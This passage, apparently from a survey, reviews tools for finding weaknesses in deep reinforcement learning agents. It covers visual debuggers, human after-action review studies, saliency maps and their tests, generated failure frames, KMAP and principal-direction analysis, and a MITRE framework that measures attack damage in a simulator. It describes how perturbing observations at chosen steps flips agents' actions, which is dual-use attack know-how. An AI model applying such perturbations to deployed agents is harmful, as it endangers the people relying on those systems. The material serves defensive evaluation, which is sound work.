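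Later systems differ mainly in what they show. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes DQNViz, which combines training statistics with views of whole episodes and short segments of them. It also describes DRLViz and DRLIVE, which display the internal memory of agents with recurrent networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers PolicyExplainer, which has three panels summarizing the whole policy and four showing single states and episodes. The table also lists Vizarel, VISITOR and RLInspect, three other research tools for developers.

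| System | What it draws | What a user can ask | Test on an attacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQNViz | Training statistics, episodes and segments of play on Atari games | How did the agent's behaviour change during training? | None known |
| DRLViz | The agent's memory over time, beside its path | Which parts of the memory change when the agent meets a certain object? | None known |
| Vizarel | Linked views of stored experiences, states and episodes | What was the agent observing at this point? | None known |
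| PolicyExplainer | Actions, rewards, policy and value function, with Q-values for single states | Why this action, why not another, and when would the agent take it? | None known |
| VISITOR | Sequences of states as paths on a map | Where do two agents begin to behave differently? | None known |
| RLInspect | States, actions, network and rewards during training | At what point did training go wrong? | None known |

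These six systems were built to help people understand or debug agents, so the empty last column isn't surprising. Several could still be useful against attacks, though this is a guess until somebody tries it. For example, VISITOR, which compares two agents, could also compare one agent with and without an attack, and RLInspect's view of training might reveal crude tampering with rewards.

An exception appeared in May 2025, five months before Wu and colleagues wrote that visual tools were lacking. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, in *xSRL*, built a graph for examining how safely an agent behaves, and tested it on attacked agents. They start with CAPS, an earlier tool of theirs that clusters states, joins them with arrows for the agent's actions, and labels each cluster in plain English using descriptions that the user supplies. To this they add two critics. One estimates the reward still to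 come, and the other estimates the risk:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[cₜ + γ cₜ₊₁ + γ² cₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The cost c is positive when the agent violates a safety constraint. If c is 1 for a collision and the collision ends the episode, Q_risk is the chance of a future collision, with later collisions counting for less. Both critics learn from an agent's recorded behaviour without access to its network, so they work with any trained agent. The graph shows each critic's average estimate for every cluster and marks whether the task or safety motivates an action.

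A cluster's average risk can hide dangerous states. If 95 of a cluster's 100 states have a risk of 0.02 and five have a risk of 0.9, the average is 0.064 and the cluster looks safe. When planning attacks, Shefin and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at individual states. They record 500 episodes, list the states in which the risk of the agent's action exceeds a threshold, and attack the agent in those states. On one agent, attacks at a rate of 50% reduced safety by about 72%. They then added a separate safe policy and a program that blocks unsafe actions, which significantly improved the agent's safety without retraining it.

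Shefin and colleagues' user study compared nine combinations of explanations and protective methods to measure how well people understood vulnerable and protected agents under attack. Participants did about equally well with xSRL and CAPS, and better with either graph than with explanations of single decisions. This supports the use of graphs but gives little sign that the added risk estimates improve understanding. The estimates were also fairly rough, with reported errors below 33.5%, a wide margin when a threshold decides which states a developer examines. Wu and colleagues' claim that such visual tools are lacking is still too strong, because xSRL was tested against attacks and falls within the period they set out to cover. However, those tests used two simulated environments and don't show that xSRL would work on a real robot or power grid.

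*ORCAID* (2026) partly addresses the problem of unrecorded states by replacing a policy with a simpler model that divides all states into regions and gives each region a linear formula for the action. In its interactive display, a user can put a simulated one-legged robot into any valid position by hand and immediately see which region and formula apply, without waiting for the robot to reach that position by itself. A linear formula also makes it easy to calculate how much a false sensor reading would change the action, as with the toy agent in the first section. However, the real policy may behave differently from the simpler model, so the developer should repeat any worrying case on the network itself.

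Other recent displays are for other kinds of agents. *GlyphBench* (2026) includes a replay view for language models that play games. The view lines up each observation with the model's written reasoning, action and reward, so researchers can spot an agent that is stuck repeating the same action. Kitware's *MIXTAPE* is an interactive tool for agents that must coordinate, where one agent's record may not explain a failure. Neither tool is mainly for studying attacks.

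### Displays of attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have built visual tools that show how attacks work on image classifiers. Bluff, which Das and colleagues presented in 2020, draws a classifier's neurons as a graph and highlights the paths through which an attack turns the correct answer into a wrong one. The user can change the strength of the attack and see which paths grow stronger or weaker. AEVis, from 2018, compares the paths of normal and attacked images and helps the user find the layer where those paths diverge.

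Both depend on comparing a clean picture with an altered copy, where any difference inside the network must come from the alteration. For an agent, this comparison works for a single step. Once the agent takes a different action, the attacked episode contains different states, and a difference in activations may come from the perturbation or from the new state. For example, if an attack at step 84 makes a Pong agent move its paddle down, its clean observation at step 90 also differs from the one in the unattacked game.

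A developer could get around this by saving both the true and the altered observation at every step of an attacked episode and feeding both to the network. The difference between the two sets of activations would show the direct effect of the perturbation at that step. Comparing the attacked episode with a separate clean episode from the same start would show the accumulated effect. None of the six systems in the table was designed around both comparisons. A display that combined them would come close to what Bluff does for classifiers and would also cover the delayed harm specific to agents.

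### People reviewing an agent step by step

A display is useful only if it helps people find an agent's faults, and researchers have done little to test whether most of these tools do. The most careful evidence concerns a procedure for using a display, described in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021). It adapts After-Action Review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for training soldiers, for people who know the agent's task well but aren't AI experts.

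A facilitator first explains the rules of the review and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer predicts what the agent should do, describes what it did, explains why, and suggests changes. The prediction comes first so that the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the agent's choice. At the end, the reviewer draws conclusions from all the decisions together. In two early studies without a comparison group, participants told Dodge and colleagues that the procedure helped them organize their thoughts.

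Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran the controlled test in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*. Their agent played a custom StarCraft II game in which two sides send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. It chose its moves by predicting how the game might continue, and the display showed these predictions as a tree. The researchers collected ten bugs, all based on mistakes the agent had made, and exaggerated those that were too small to notice. In one bug, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two units of a certain type, although the enemy's single building could produce only one at a time. Five of the bugs were errors about the next state of the game, and the other five were about the chance of winning.

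The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience with such games and had never taken an AI class. A coin flip put 33 in the review group and 32 in the comparison group. Everyone saw the same replay and tree, and spent between 10 and 40 minutes on each of two decisions. Both groups wrote down a prediction of the agent's next move before watching it. Afterwards, the comparison group only had to say what the agent had done, and could search the tree freely for problems. The review group also had to explain why the agent had done it and suggest changes. They could label the problems they found, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

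| Average per participant | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten bugs found) | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision (share of reports that were real bugs) | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The difference in precision was smaller (p = 0.046) and was no longer statistically significant when Khanna and colleagues analyzed each type of bug separately. For each of the ten bugs, a larger share of the review group than of the other group found it. Khanna and colleagues say that the review group's members were almost six times as likely to find any given bug, but their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. If 40% of one group and 10% of the other find a bug, the odds ratio is 6, but the first group is four times as likely to find it. The review group's recall was about 2.9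 times the other group's.

The procedure helped, but even with the review, people missed about three quarters of the bugs, and more than four in five of their reports were wrong. They also had plenty of time and knew that the display contained problems. An operator with seconds to decide would have neither advantage. The study can't show which part of the procedure helped, because the review group differed from the other group in its questions, labels and search order. The bugs were also the agent's own mistakes, which nobody was trying to hide, whereas an attacker may choose perturbations that leave few visible signs.

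Khanna and colleagues also selected the two decisions for their participants, who therefore skipped the hard task of choosing which decisions to examine. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues redesigned the display to help people choose. The user starts with a timeline of the whole game, picks suspicious decisions, replays them, and then opens the tree of predictions. Each level comes with a form containing the review questions. A related tool in *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) supports a group debriefing after people and AI agents build something together in Minecraft.

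Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate their display with a fictional user, Jane, who examines a real agent they trained. Jane sees the health of the agent's lower base drop suddenly from decision 13 and works backwards. At decision 11, the enemy bought nine marines for the lower lane, but the agent had predicted one unit of another type. At decision 12, the agent bought troops for the upper lane and left the lower one exposed. Jane then opens the tree for decision 13 and finds two purchases that differ only by one marine, the weakest unit in the game. The agent gave one a 98.7% chance of winning and the other 0.5%.

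That last finding matters for security, even though no attacker was involved. A model whose estimate collapses over one marine is very sensitive to small changes, which is what attackers exploit when they perturb an observation. But Jane started her search from a lost game and a drop on a chart. If an attacker had made the agent lose some troops but not the game, she might have seen nothing on the timeline to investigate.

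## Showing which inputs sway an agent's decisions

A replay or a graph can show that a Pong agent moved down when it should have moved up, but not what on the screen led it to do so. Saliency maps, the heat maps from the previous section, address this for a single step.

### Gradients and blurs

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For the toy agent in the first section, the score for up exceeds the score for down by 0.6x − 0.5y. The gradient of this difference is 0.6 for x and −0.5 for y, so the map would colour x slightly more strongly. FGSM uses the same kind of gradient but keeps only the signs. A gradient map shows roughly where a tiny change would help an attacker most.

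Such maps are hard to read, because the gradient often points towards changes with no physical meaning, such as speckles that no game would draw. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead measured what happens when the agent loses sight of one small area. They blurred the current image Iₜ around the pixel (i, j):

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j)

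Here A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of the whole image, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fades towards 0 a few pixels away, so the rest of the image stays sharp. The saliency of that pixel is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(Iₜ) − u(Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²

where u stands for the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. Suppose that blurring the ball changes the scores for up, down and stay from (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) to (1.4, 1.5, 0.5). The saliency is ½ × (0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.305, and the agent now prefers down. Greydanus and colleagues computed the score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80 image instead of 6,400. They made a second map in the same way for the agent's estimate of the value function.

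A high saliency score doesn't always mean that the agent would act differently. If a blur raised all three scores by 1, the saliency would be 1.5, but the action probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers a 2020 method by Puri and colleagues that addresses this problem by scoring a region on how much it affects the chosen action compared with the other actions.

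### Agents that relied on unintended cues

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the ball. From watching the agent play, the researchers had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. After seeing the maps, they concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game and this opponent were fully predictable. That is plausible, but they report no test against a different opponent.

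Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they knew beforehand which agents should rely on certain pixels. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps distinguished the groups by showing that only the agents with useful hints relied on the hint pixels.

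Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 11 students judged the control agent more robust and 15 chose the one that used the hints. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. But every student saw the videos without maps first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

The hint pixels are a fair model of an agent that relies on something it shouldn't, but a worse model of a backdoor, because the hints were present in every frame. A backdoor's trigger is absent from clean frames, so a saliency map of those frames can't highlight it.

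Saliency maps also helped explain poor play. Several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents followed the corridors they had already cleared and ignored the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them.

### Testing the maps by changing the game

In most of these examples, a person looks at a highlighted area and infers a reason for the agent's behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers checked such inferences. In 11 of the 90 papers they reviewed, they found a total of 46 claims about agents that were supported with saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with any further evidence.

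Atrey and colleagues proposed turning each claim drawn from a saliency map into a prediction, then testing it by changing the state of the game, whereas blurring changes only the image. They used ToyBox, a set of Atari games with editable internal state, and repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues ran their first test on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it and score quickly. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, and people have inferred that agents aim for it. If agents aimed for tunnels wherever they appeared, the highlight should move with the tunnel when it is shifted sideways. Instead, the highlight weakened when the bricks were moved left and strengthened when they were moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not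 restore the original pattern. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so the map was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, showed random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The saliency of the score hardly changed, but the agent's rewards fell by different amounts. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

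The third test checked the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies was clearly more salient when it was near (r = −0.275), so Atrey and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they report no correlation between distance and saliency. But when they moved that enemy themselves, the correlation almost vanished (r = −0.028), and it was no stronger than −0.063 for any of the others.

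They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it on their own. That conclusion is sound, but the results are a weaker argument against using saliency maps to look for weaknesses. In Amidar, the map correctly highlighted the displayed score as an input that could be changed to hurt the agent, although it couldn't show which change would hurt it most.

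Atrey and colleagues also object that a blur creates images the game would never produce, so the network's response may be a poor guide to how it handles real situations. An attacker who alters pixels creates impossible images too, and Atrey and colleagues put adversarial perturbations in the same category as most saliency methods. A saliency map can therefore help an assessor find pixels worth attacking even if it doesn't explain well why the agent plays well. The Breakout result shows that relying on a single frame is risky, because the same object may matter much more in one place than in another.

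### Maps with better tests

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to answer these objections by measuring saliency over many images and then testing what it implied about behaviour. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the neurons of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averaged these sums over 50 images. They call an object's share of the total relevance its attention.

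In Breakout, agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns, ended up giving about 60% of their attention to the bricks. Agents trained with PPO or A2C, a relative of A3C, gave them about 20%. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

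For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, which means the agents lost nearly all their reward. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks altered a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any agent.

This is a better test than most because an intervention confirmed what the maps suggested. However, DQN and QR-DQN differ from the other two algorithms in ways besides their attention to bricks. Comparing agents trained with the same algorithm but different levels of attention would test more directly whether attention predicts fragility.

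In another experiment, Beylier and colleagues added a second ball to Pong that earned no reward. The agents still gave it some attention, and when they could reach only one ball, they sometimes went for the worthless one. An attacker might be able to use such a ball as a decoy, though the experiment didn't test this. The main findings held with three other saliency methods. The approach requires someone to label the objects in advance, and a perturbation spread thinly across the background might not belong to any labeled object.

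Even a good behavioural test can't confirm that a map shows the network's computation, because nobody knows what that computation is. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues could check their maps against a known answer only for the hint pixels. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can compute gradients through it. Their two versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a standard emulator on all 64 games they support. Researchers can now compare a saliency method's output with the known steps by which, for example, a joystick movement changes a pixel. So far this provides a known answer only for the console, not for an agent that plays on it, and their published gradient study is qualitative.

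### Generating situations that reveal a weakness

A saliency map needs an existing observation, so it can't reveal a weakness in a situation nobody has recorded. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) describes a way to generate new observations that make the agent respond in a way the user has chosen.

The method first trains a generator on 10,000 frames of the agent's experience. One network compresses each frame into 100 numbers, and another rebuilds the frame from them. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt frame look like the original and produce the same output from the agent. They are also trained to keep the 100 numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so that random draws from that distribution give plausible frames.

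The user then specifies a target, and the program adjusts the 100 numbers until the frame meets it. One target is a low value for the agent's best action, which gives situations where it expects to do badly whatever it does. For critical situations, the program looks for a large gap between the best and worst actions:

gap = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Rupprecht and colleagues use smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum Q-values so that the program can be optimized with gradients. Lin and colleagues' rule for timing attacks uses almost the same quantity, but with probabilities instead of Q-values. The critical situations produced by the generator are therefore similar to the moments when an attacker using that rule would attack.

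Small details matter in these frames. When Rupprecht and colleagues made a Pong agent play from frames rebuilt by an ordinary generator, its average score fell from 14 to −8, because the generator tended to leave out the tiny ball. They restored the score to 14 by giving extra weight to the pixels marked by a saliency map and by comparing the agent's outputs on the original and rebuilt frames. In Q*bert, the agent scored 31 on rebuilt frames and 64 on the originals, so the rebuilt frames probably lack something the agent uses.

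Rupprecht and colleagues used the method to find a clear flaw in an agent that played Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to surface for air. For each possible action, they generated frames in which the agent valued that action highly. Frames with little oxygen appeared for every action, although going up was the only sensible one. When they watched the agent play, it died mostly from suffocation, not from collisions. They admit that someone could have found this by reviewing the 10,000 recorded frames, but reviewing a handful of generated ones was much quicker.

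Rupprecht and colleagues also tested driving agents in a simulator. When they generated frames in which the first agent wanted to brake, most contained cars or people, but one showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent sometimes braked for no reason. They trained another agent among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. The generated frames in which this agent expected a low return showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never a person about to be hit. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognize the danger. They then put it among pedestrians who stepped into the road while looking at their phones, and it ran into them.

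The missing pedestrians were a useful clue but weak evidence by themselves. If the generator's training frames contained few near-collisions with people, it may have been unable to draw one. The test with distracted pedestrians settled the question here, and anyone who uses the method needs a similar follow-up. Generated driving frames differed from their nearest training frame in about 25% of their pixels on average, so the generator wasn't just copying, but a new frame may show a scene that could never occur.

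### Directions in which a policy is unstable

Another approach looks directly for changes to an observation that would flip the agent's choice. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, proposed a map called KMAP that sets one pixel at a time to zero. If the agent's best action is a* for the true observation and a′ for the altered one, the pixel's value on the map is

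K(i, j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′)

The value is zero unless altering the pixel changes the action, in which case it estimates how harmful the mistake is. In the earlier Pong example, a pixel whose removal switched the agent from up to down would score 1.509, the regret for that mistake.

Because KMAP changes pixels one at a time, it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The toy agent at (0.5, 0.5) moves up with a gap of 0.05. Setting x to zero changes the gap to −0.25 and flips the action. Setting y to zero raises the gap to 0.30 and leaves the action unchanged, so KMAP would leave y blank. But the attack in the first section had to change both numbers, because lowering x alone by 0.05 leaves a gap of 0.02 and the agent still moves up.

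Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches them to choose the same action when the observation changes slightly. The method, SA-DDQN, adds a penalty when a small change could raise another action's Q-value above the best action's. In all four games, the KMAPs of the adversarially trained agents were concentrated on fewer pixels. Korkmaz measured concentration as the sum of a map's values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For n equally important pixels this ratio is √n, so its square gives a rough pixel count. In Pong the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary agent and 1.95 for the adversarially trained one, or about 2,480 pixels and four. The ratio is the same for a faint map and a strong one, so it doesn't show whether the adversarially trained agent was safer or weaker overall.

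Adversarial training also changed which pixels the agents were sensitive to. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of the screen that it could never visit, while the adversarially trained agent was sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, both were sensitive to the fuel gauge, which is reasonable because an agent that runs out of fuel loses a life. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others.

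The same paper looked for the smallest perturbations that changed the agent's action. For adversarially trained agents, these perturbations were concentrated at lower spatial frequencies, so they varied smoothly over larger areas instead of from one pixel to the next. All were smaller than 1/255 per pixel, the limit within which SA-DDQN is meant to certify the agent's choice. A valid certificate guarantees that no perturbation within that limit changes the action, so either these observations had no certificate or something in the certification failed.

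### Unstable directions across whole episodes

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved from single pixels to directions, each of which is a pattern of changes across the whole image. For every observation in a set of episodes, the method computes the gradient gᵢ that points in the direction in which the agent's preferred action loses probability fastest. It then finds the one direction z, of length 1, that best matches all n gradients:

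G = the z that maximizes (1/n) Σ (z · gᵢ)²

For the toy agent, every gradient points along (−0.6, 0.5), so G is that direction scaled to length 1, (−0.77, 0.64). A real network's gradients vary, and G captures the pattern they have most in common. Because G has one number per input, a developer can display it as an image. In ordinary Pong, the image highlights the area where the agent's paddle meets the ball. Korkmaz notes that image compression reverses the signs in this picture, but this doesn't matter because z and −z fit the formula equally well.

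To compare attacked episodes with clean ones, the paper measures how well the principal direction from the attacked episodes fits the gradients from the clean episodes. If the average of (z · gᵢ)² over the clean episodes is 4 along their own principal direction and 2.08 along the direction from the attacked episodes, the feature correlation quotient is 2.08 / 4 = 0.52. A value of 1 means both directions fit the clean gradients equally well. The table gives the results for ordinary agents, comparing each set of altered episodes with clean ones.

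| Observations in the second set | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Nesterov momentum attack | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Elastic-net attack | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Brightness and contrast changed | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
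| Image compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Blurring | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool search for the smallest change that flips the action. The elastic-net attack also favours changing few pixels, and the Nesterov attack takes repeated gradient steps with momentum. Korkmaz suggests that the attacks' different effects on the principal direction could help identify the type of attack. But the attacks rank differently in different games. Carlini–Wagner disturbs the principal direction least in Freeway and most in Pong, so a developer would need reference values for each agent and game.

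For adversarially trained agents, the picture of G showed small, separate patches, in different places from those of ordinary agents. Korkmaz also found that in RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient varied much more from step to step in adversarially trained agents than in ordinary ones, which suggests brief moments of extreme sensitivity that an attacker could wait for. Korkmaz treats these results as evidence that agents with certified training still learn fragile features. The pictures alone don't establish that, because even a very stable agent has a principal direction, and scaling it to length 1 hides how sensitive the agent is. The average of (z · gᵢ)² along G would show this sensitivity, and a developer should report it next to the picture.

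### What the pictures reveal about an attack

Suppose a Pong agent unexpectedly loses several points, and its developer suspects that someone altered the recorded observations. A saliency map that highlights an empty part of the screen would be a reason to look closer, since Huang and colleagues found a perturbation that in effect drew a fake ball. It would not prove an attack, because unattacked agents also rely on odd areas. In addition, the blur smooths away part of any perturbation along with the picture beneath it, so the map may show the agent's reliance on either. If the developer has the true observations, subtracting them from the recorded ones reveals the alteration without a saliency map. The map is then useful for judging which part of the alteration swayed the agent.

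Beylier's attention profile would show which objects an attacker might benefit from recolouring or imitating. Since the profile averages over many frames, it could easily hide a perturbation on a few well-chosen steps. Rupprecht's generated frames give the developer situations to test before deployment, but they cannot show what happened in a recorded episode or whether an attacker could bring the generated situations about.

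A KMAP can identify single pixels that deserve protection, such as those of a fuel gauge. A blank area on the map doesn't mean the agent is safe from changes there, since FGSM combines many small changes.

The principal direction can show that a set of episodes has changed, but not what caused the change. In BankHeist, the elastic-net attack and an ordinary change in brightness and contrast both give a quotient of 0.31. In Freeway, the Carlini–Wagner attack gives 0.95, so close to the clean value of 0.99 that a developer might overlook it. Rotating the image, as a loose camera mount could, gives 0.14. A developer who sees the quotient fall should check the camera as well as look for an attacker.

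## Measuring the damage an attack could do before deployment

An attack that changes an agent's action may make the agent lose the game or have no effect on the result. To decide which weaknesses to fix first, a developer has to follow each mistake to the end of the episode and see how much harm it did.

*A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a simulator to measure the damage an attack could do. Its six authors work at MITRE, and four of them also helped develop ARLIN, the tool that maps an agent's recorded states.

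### From a changed observation to a changed outcome

The developer records ordinary episodes. A program then goes back to one recorded step and changes one number in the observation, using FGSM by default. The true state stays the same, so the attack can affect the game only by changing the agent's action. If the action hardly changes, the program drops the attack. Otherwise it lets the agent make the wrong move, plays the rest of the episode without further attacks, and compares the ending with the original episode's. It repeats this for the other numbers in the observation and for every step except the last.

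When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, any different action counts as a change. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the developer has to choose how large a difference counts as a change. A high threshold saves computing time but misses attacks that work through small deviations.

The outcomes to compare are called properties. A property can be whether the agent won, how many penalties it collected, or how long the episode lasted. Simulations often contain chance events, so the program can run both versions several times. The property impact is then the average over all pairs of an attacked and an unattacked outcome:

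impact = (1 / (n′ × n)) Σ Σ D(p′, p)

Here p′ stands for each of the n′ outcomes with the attack, p stands for each of the n outcomes without it, and D is a rule for comparing two outcomes. The simplest rule is the difference p′ − p. Suppose two attacked runs end with 4 and 5 enemy machines still working, and two unattacked runs both end with 3. The four differences are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and their average gives an impact of 6 / 4 = 1.5 machines.

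Another rule gives 1 if the outcomes differ and 0 if they don't, which makes the impact 1 in this example. A third gives 1 only if the difference exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, two of the four differences exceed it, so the impact is 0.5.

The yes-or-no rules can give a nonzero impact for an attack that has no effect. Suppose episodes end with 3 or 5 machines by chance, and both the attacked and unattacked runs give {3, 5}. Two of the four pairs of attacked and unattacked runs differ, so the second rule gives an impact of 0.5, while the plain difference correctly averages to 0. A developer who uses a yes-or-no rule should also compare unattacked runs with each other and subtract the result.

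The sign of the difference matters too. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, introduced property impact as an absolute value, so an attack that helps the agent looks the same as one that harms it. Bissey and colleagues keep the sign in their main measure. (Neither version is yet a measure of risk, which also depends on how likely the attack is.)

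### Realistic attacks and the cost of simulating them

A simulator lets an attacker set any number to any value, so Bissey and colleagues propose three rough criteria for a realistic attack. First, the attack must be feasible, meaning that the environment could produce the altered observation. A speedometer reading of −900 km/h would fail. Second, the attack should change only a known and preferably small set of numbers, in ways a faulty sensor might. Third, the attacks should have low severity, meaning that, averaged over an episode, they have little effect on what an expert would do in the agent's place. The attacker may therefore make harmless changes often but severe ones only rarely.

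Changing one number at one step satisfies the second and third criteria almost automatically. Making the change feasible requires knowledge of the environment, because FGSM does not account for which values are possible. If an entry can only be 0 or 1, adding 0.1 to it produces an observation that never occurs.

The program has to simulate about N × L steps, where N is the number of attacks that change the agent's action and L is the average number of steps left in the episode. For example, changing one number at a time in 10,000 recorded observations of 100 numbers each gives a million attacks to try. If 30% of them changed the action with an average of 10 steps left, the program would have to simulate three million steps, and several times that if it repeated each run to average out chance. Attacks early in a long episode take the most computation. The MITRE team reduced the computation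 by dividing the attacks into groups and simulating a sample from each, so that rare kinds of attack still appeared in the results.

### CyberStrike

Bissey and colleagues tested the method on CyberStrike, a strategy game they built. The agent controls four hackers that try to break into a network of eight red machines and disable a target. Other machines defend the target, and some of those have defenders of their own. A hacker that attacks a machine whose defender still works is out for the rest of the episode. The agent starts without knowing which machines defend which, but one of its hackers can eavesdrop to find out at no risk. The best strategy is to eavesdrop first and then work inwards from the undefended machines.

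The agents trained with DQN or A2C until they won 90% of their games. The team then recorded 10,000 steps, making 5% of the actions random to include situations the agents would otherwise avoid. They attacked the recorded observations and measured, among other things, how many red machines survived. The attacker is on the red side, so a higher count is better for the attacker.

The most damaging input to change for a DQN agent recorded whether red machine 3 defends red machine 2. If the attacker hides this connection, the agent may attack machine 2 too early and lose a hacker. Eight of the ten most damaging inputs described such connections, and the team concluded that the agent's information about the network was the attacker's best target. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 64 of the agent's 100 inputs describe connections. Ten inputs picked at random would include at least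 eight connection inputs about 23% of the time.

The ranking also seems to average only over attacks that changed the action, since the program simulates only those. Suppose attacking input A changes the action in 2% of attempts, and each success saves two red machines on average. Attacking input B changes the action in 40% of attempts, and each success saves half a machine on average. A ranks higher, even though the average attempt saves 0.04 machines on A and 0.2 on B. A developer should report both the success rate and the damage per success.

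The effect of the attack depended heavily on timing. When the attacker changed the top-ranked entry in either of the first two steps, fewer red machines survived than without an attack, so the attack helped the agent. From the third step on, it hurt the agent, and the average damage was greatest at steps 10 and 15. The early attacks may have helped because the agent starts without knowing any connections. In the published setup, machine 3 does defend machine 2, so changing that entry at the start could have given the agent correct information, though this is a guess.

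The averages for different steps may not be fully comparable, because only longer episodes reach step 15, and the agent may already have been struggling in those. The best time to attack also varies between agents. Early attacks were especially harmful to the world-model agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the CyberStrike agents have no memory that could carry an early error forward, and each simulated attack lasted one step.

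Falsifying information that should not affect the agent's choice can reveal faults, even if no attacker would bother to do it. For example, once the agent has disabled a red machine, it no longer matters whether that machine defends another, so a good player would ignore false information about that defense. If the agent changes its action anyway, the developer has found a flaw in what it learned.

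### A map coloured by damage

The framework also produces a map like ARLIN's, but Bissey and colleagues colour each recorded observation by how much attacks at that point changed a chosen property. A developer can then see in which situations an attack would be dangerous, whereas a ranking of inputs shows only which inputs would be dangerous if attacked.

On the team's CyberStrike map, episodes take various routes from the upper left to the lower right. Attacks in a dense area at the upper right seldom changed the number of surviving red machines, while attacks in the sparser areas on the left were more likely to increase it. The team suggests this is because the agent had less practice in those situations.

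That explanation is plausible, but the map can't confirm it. An area that looks sparse on a t-SNE map may not be sparse in the network. The points also come from recordings made after training, some with forced random actions. Counting how often the agent met similar situations during training would test the explanation directly.

Like xSRL, which appeared in the same month, the map is still evidence against Wu and colleagues' claim about visual tools, because it shows the measured effects of attacks. But the MITRE team did not test whether the map helps people find weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

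### Whether an attack on one agent works on another

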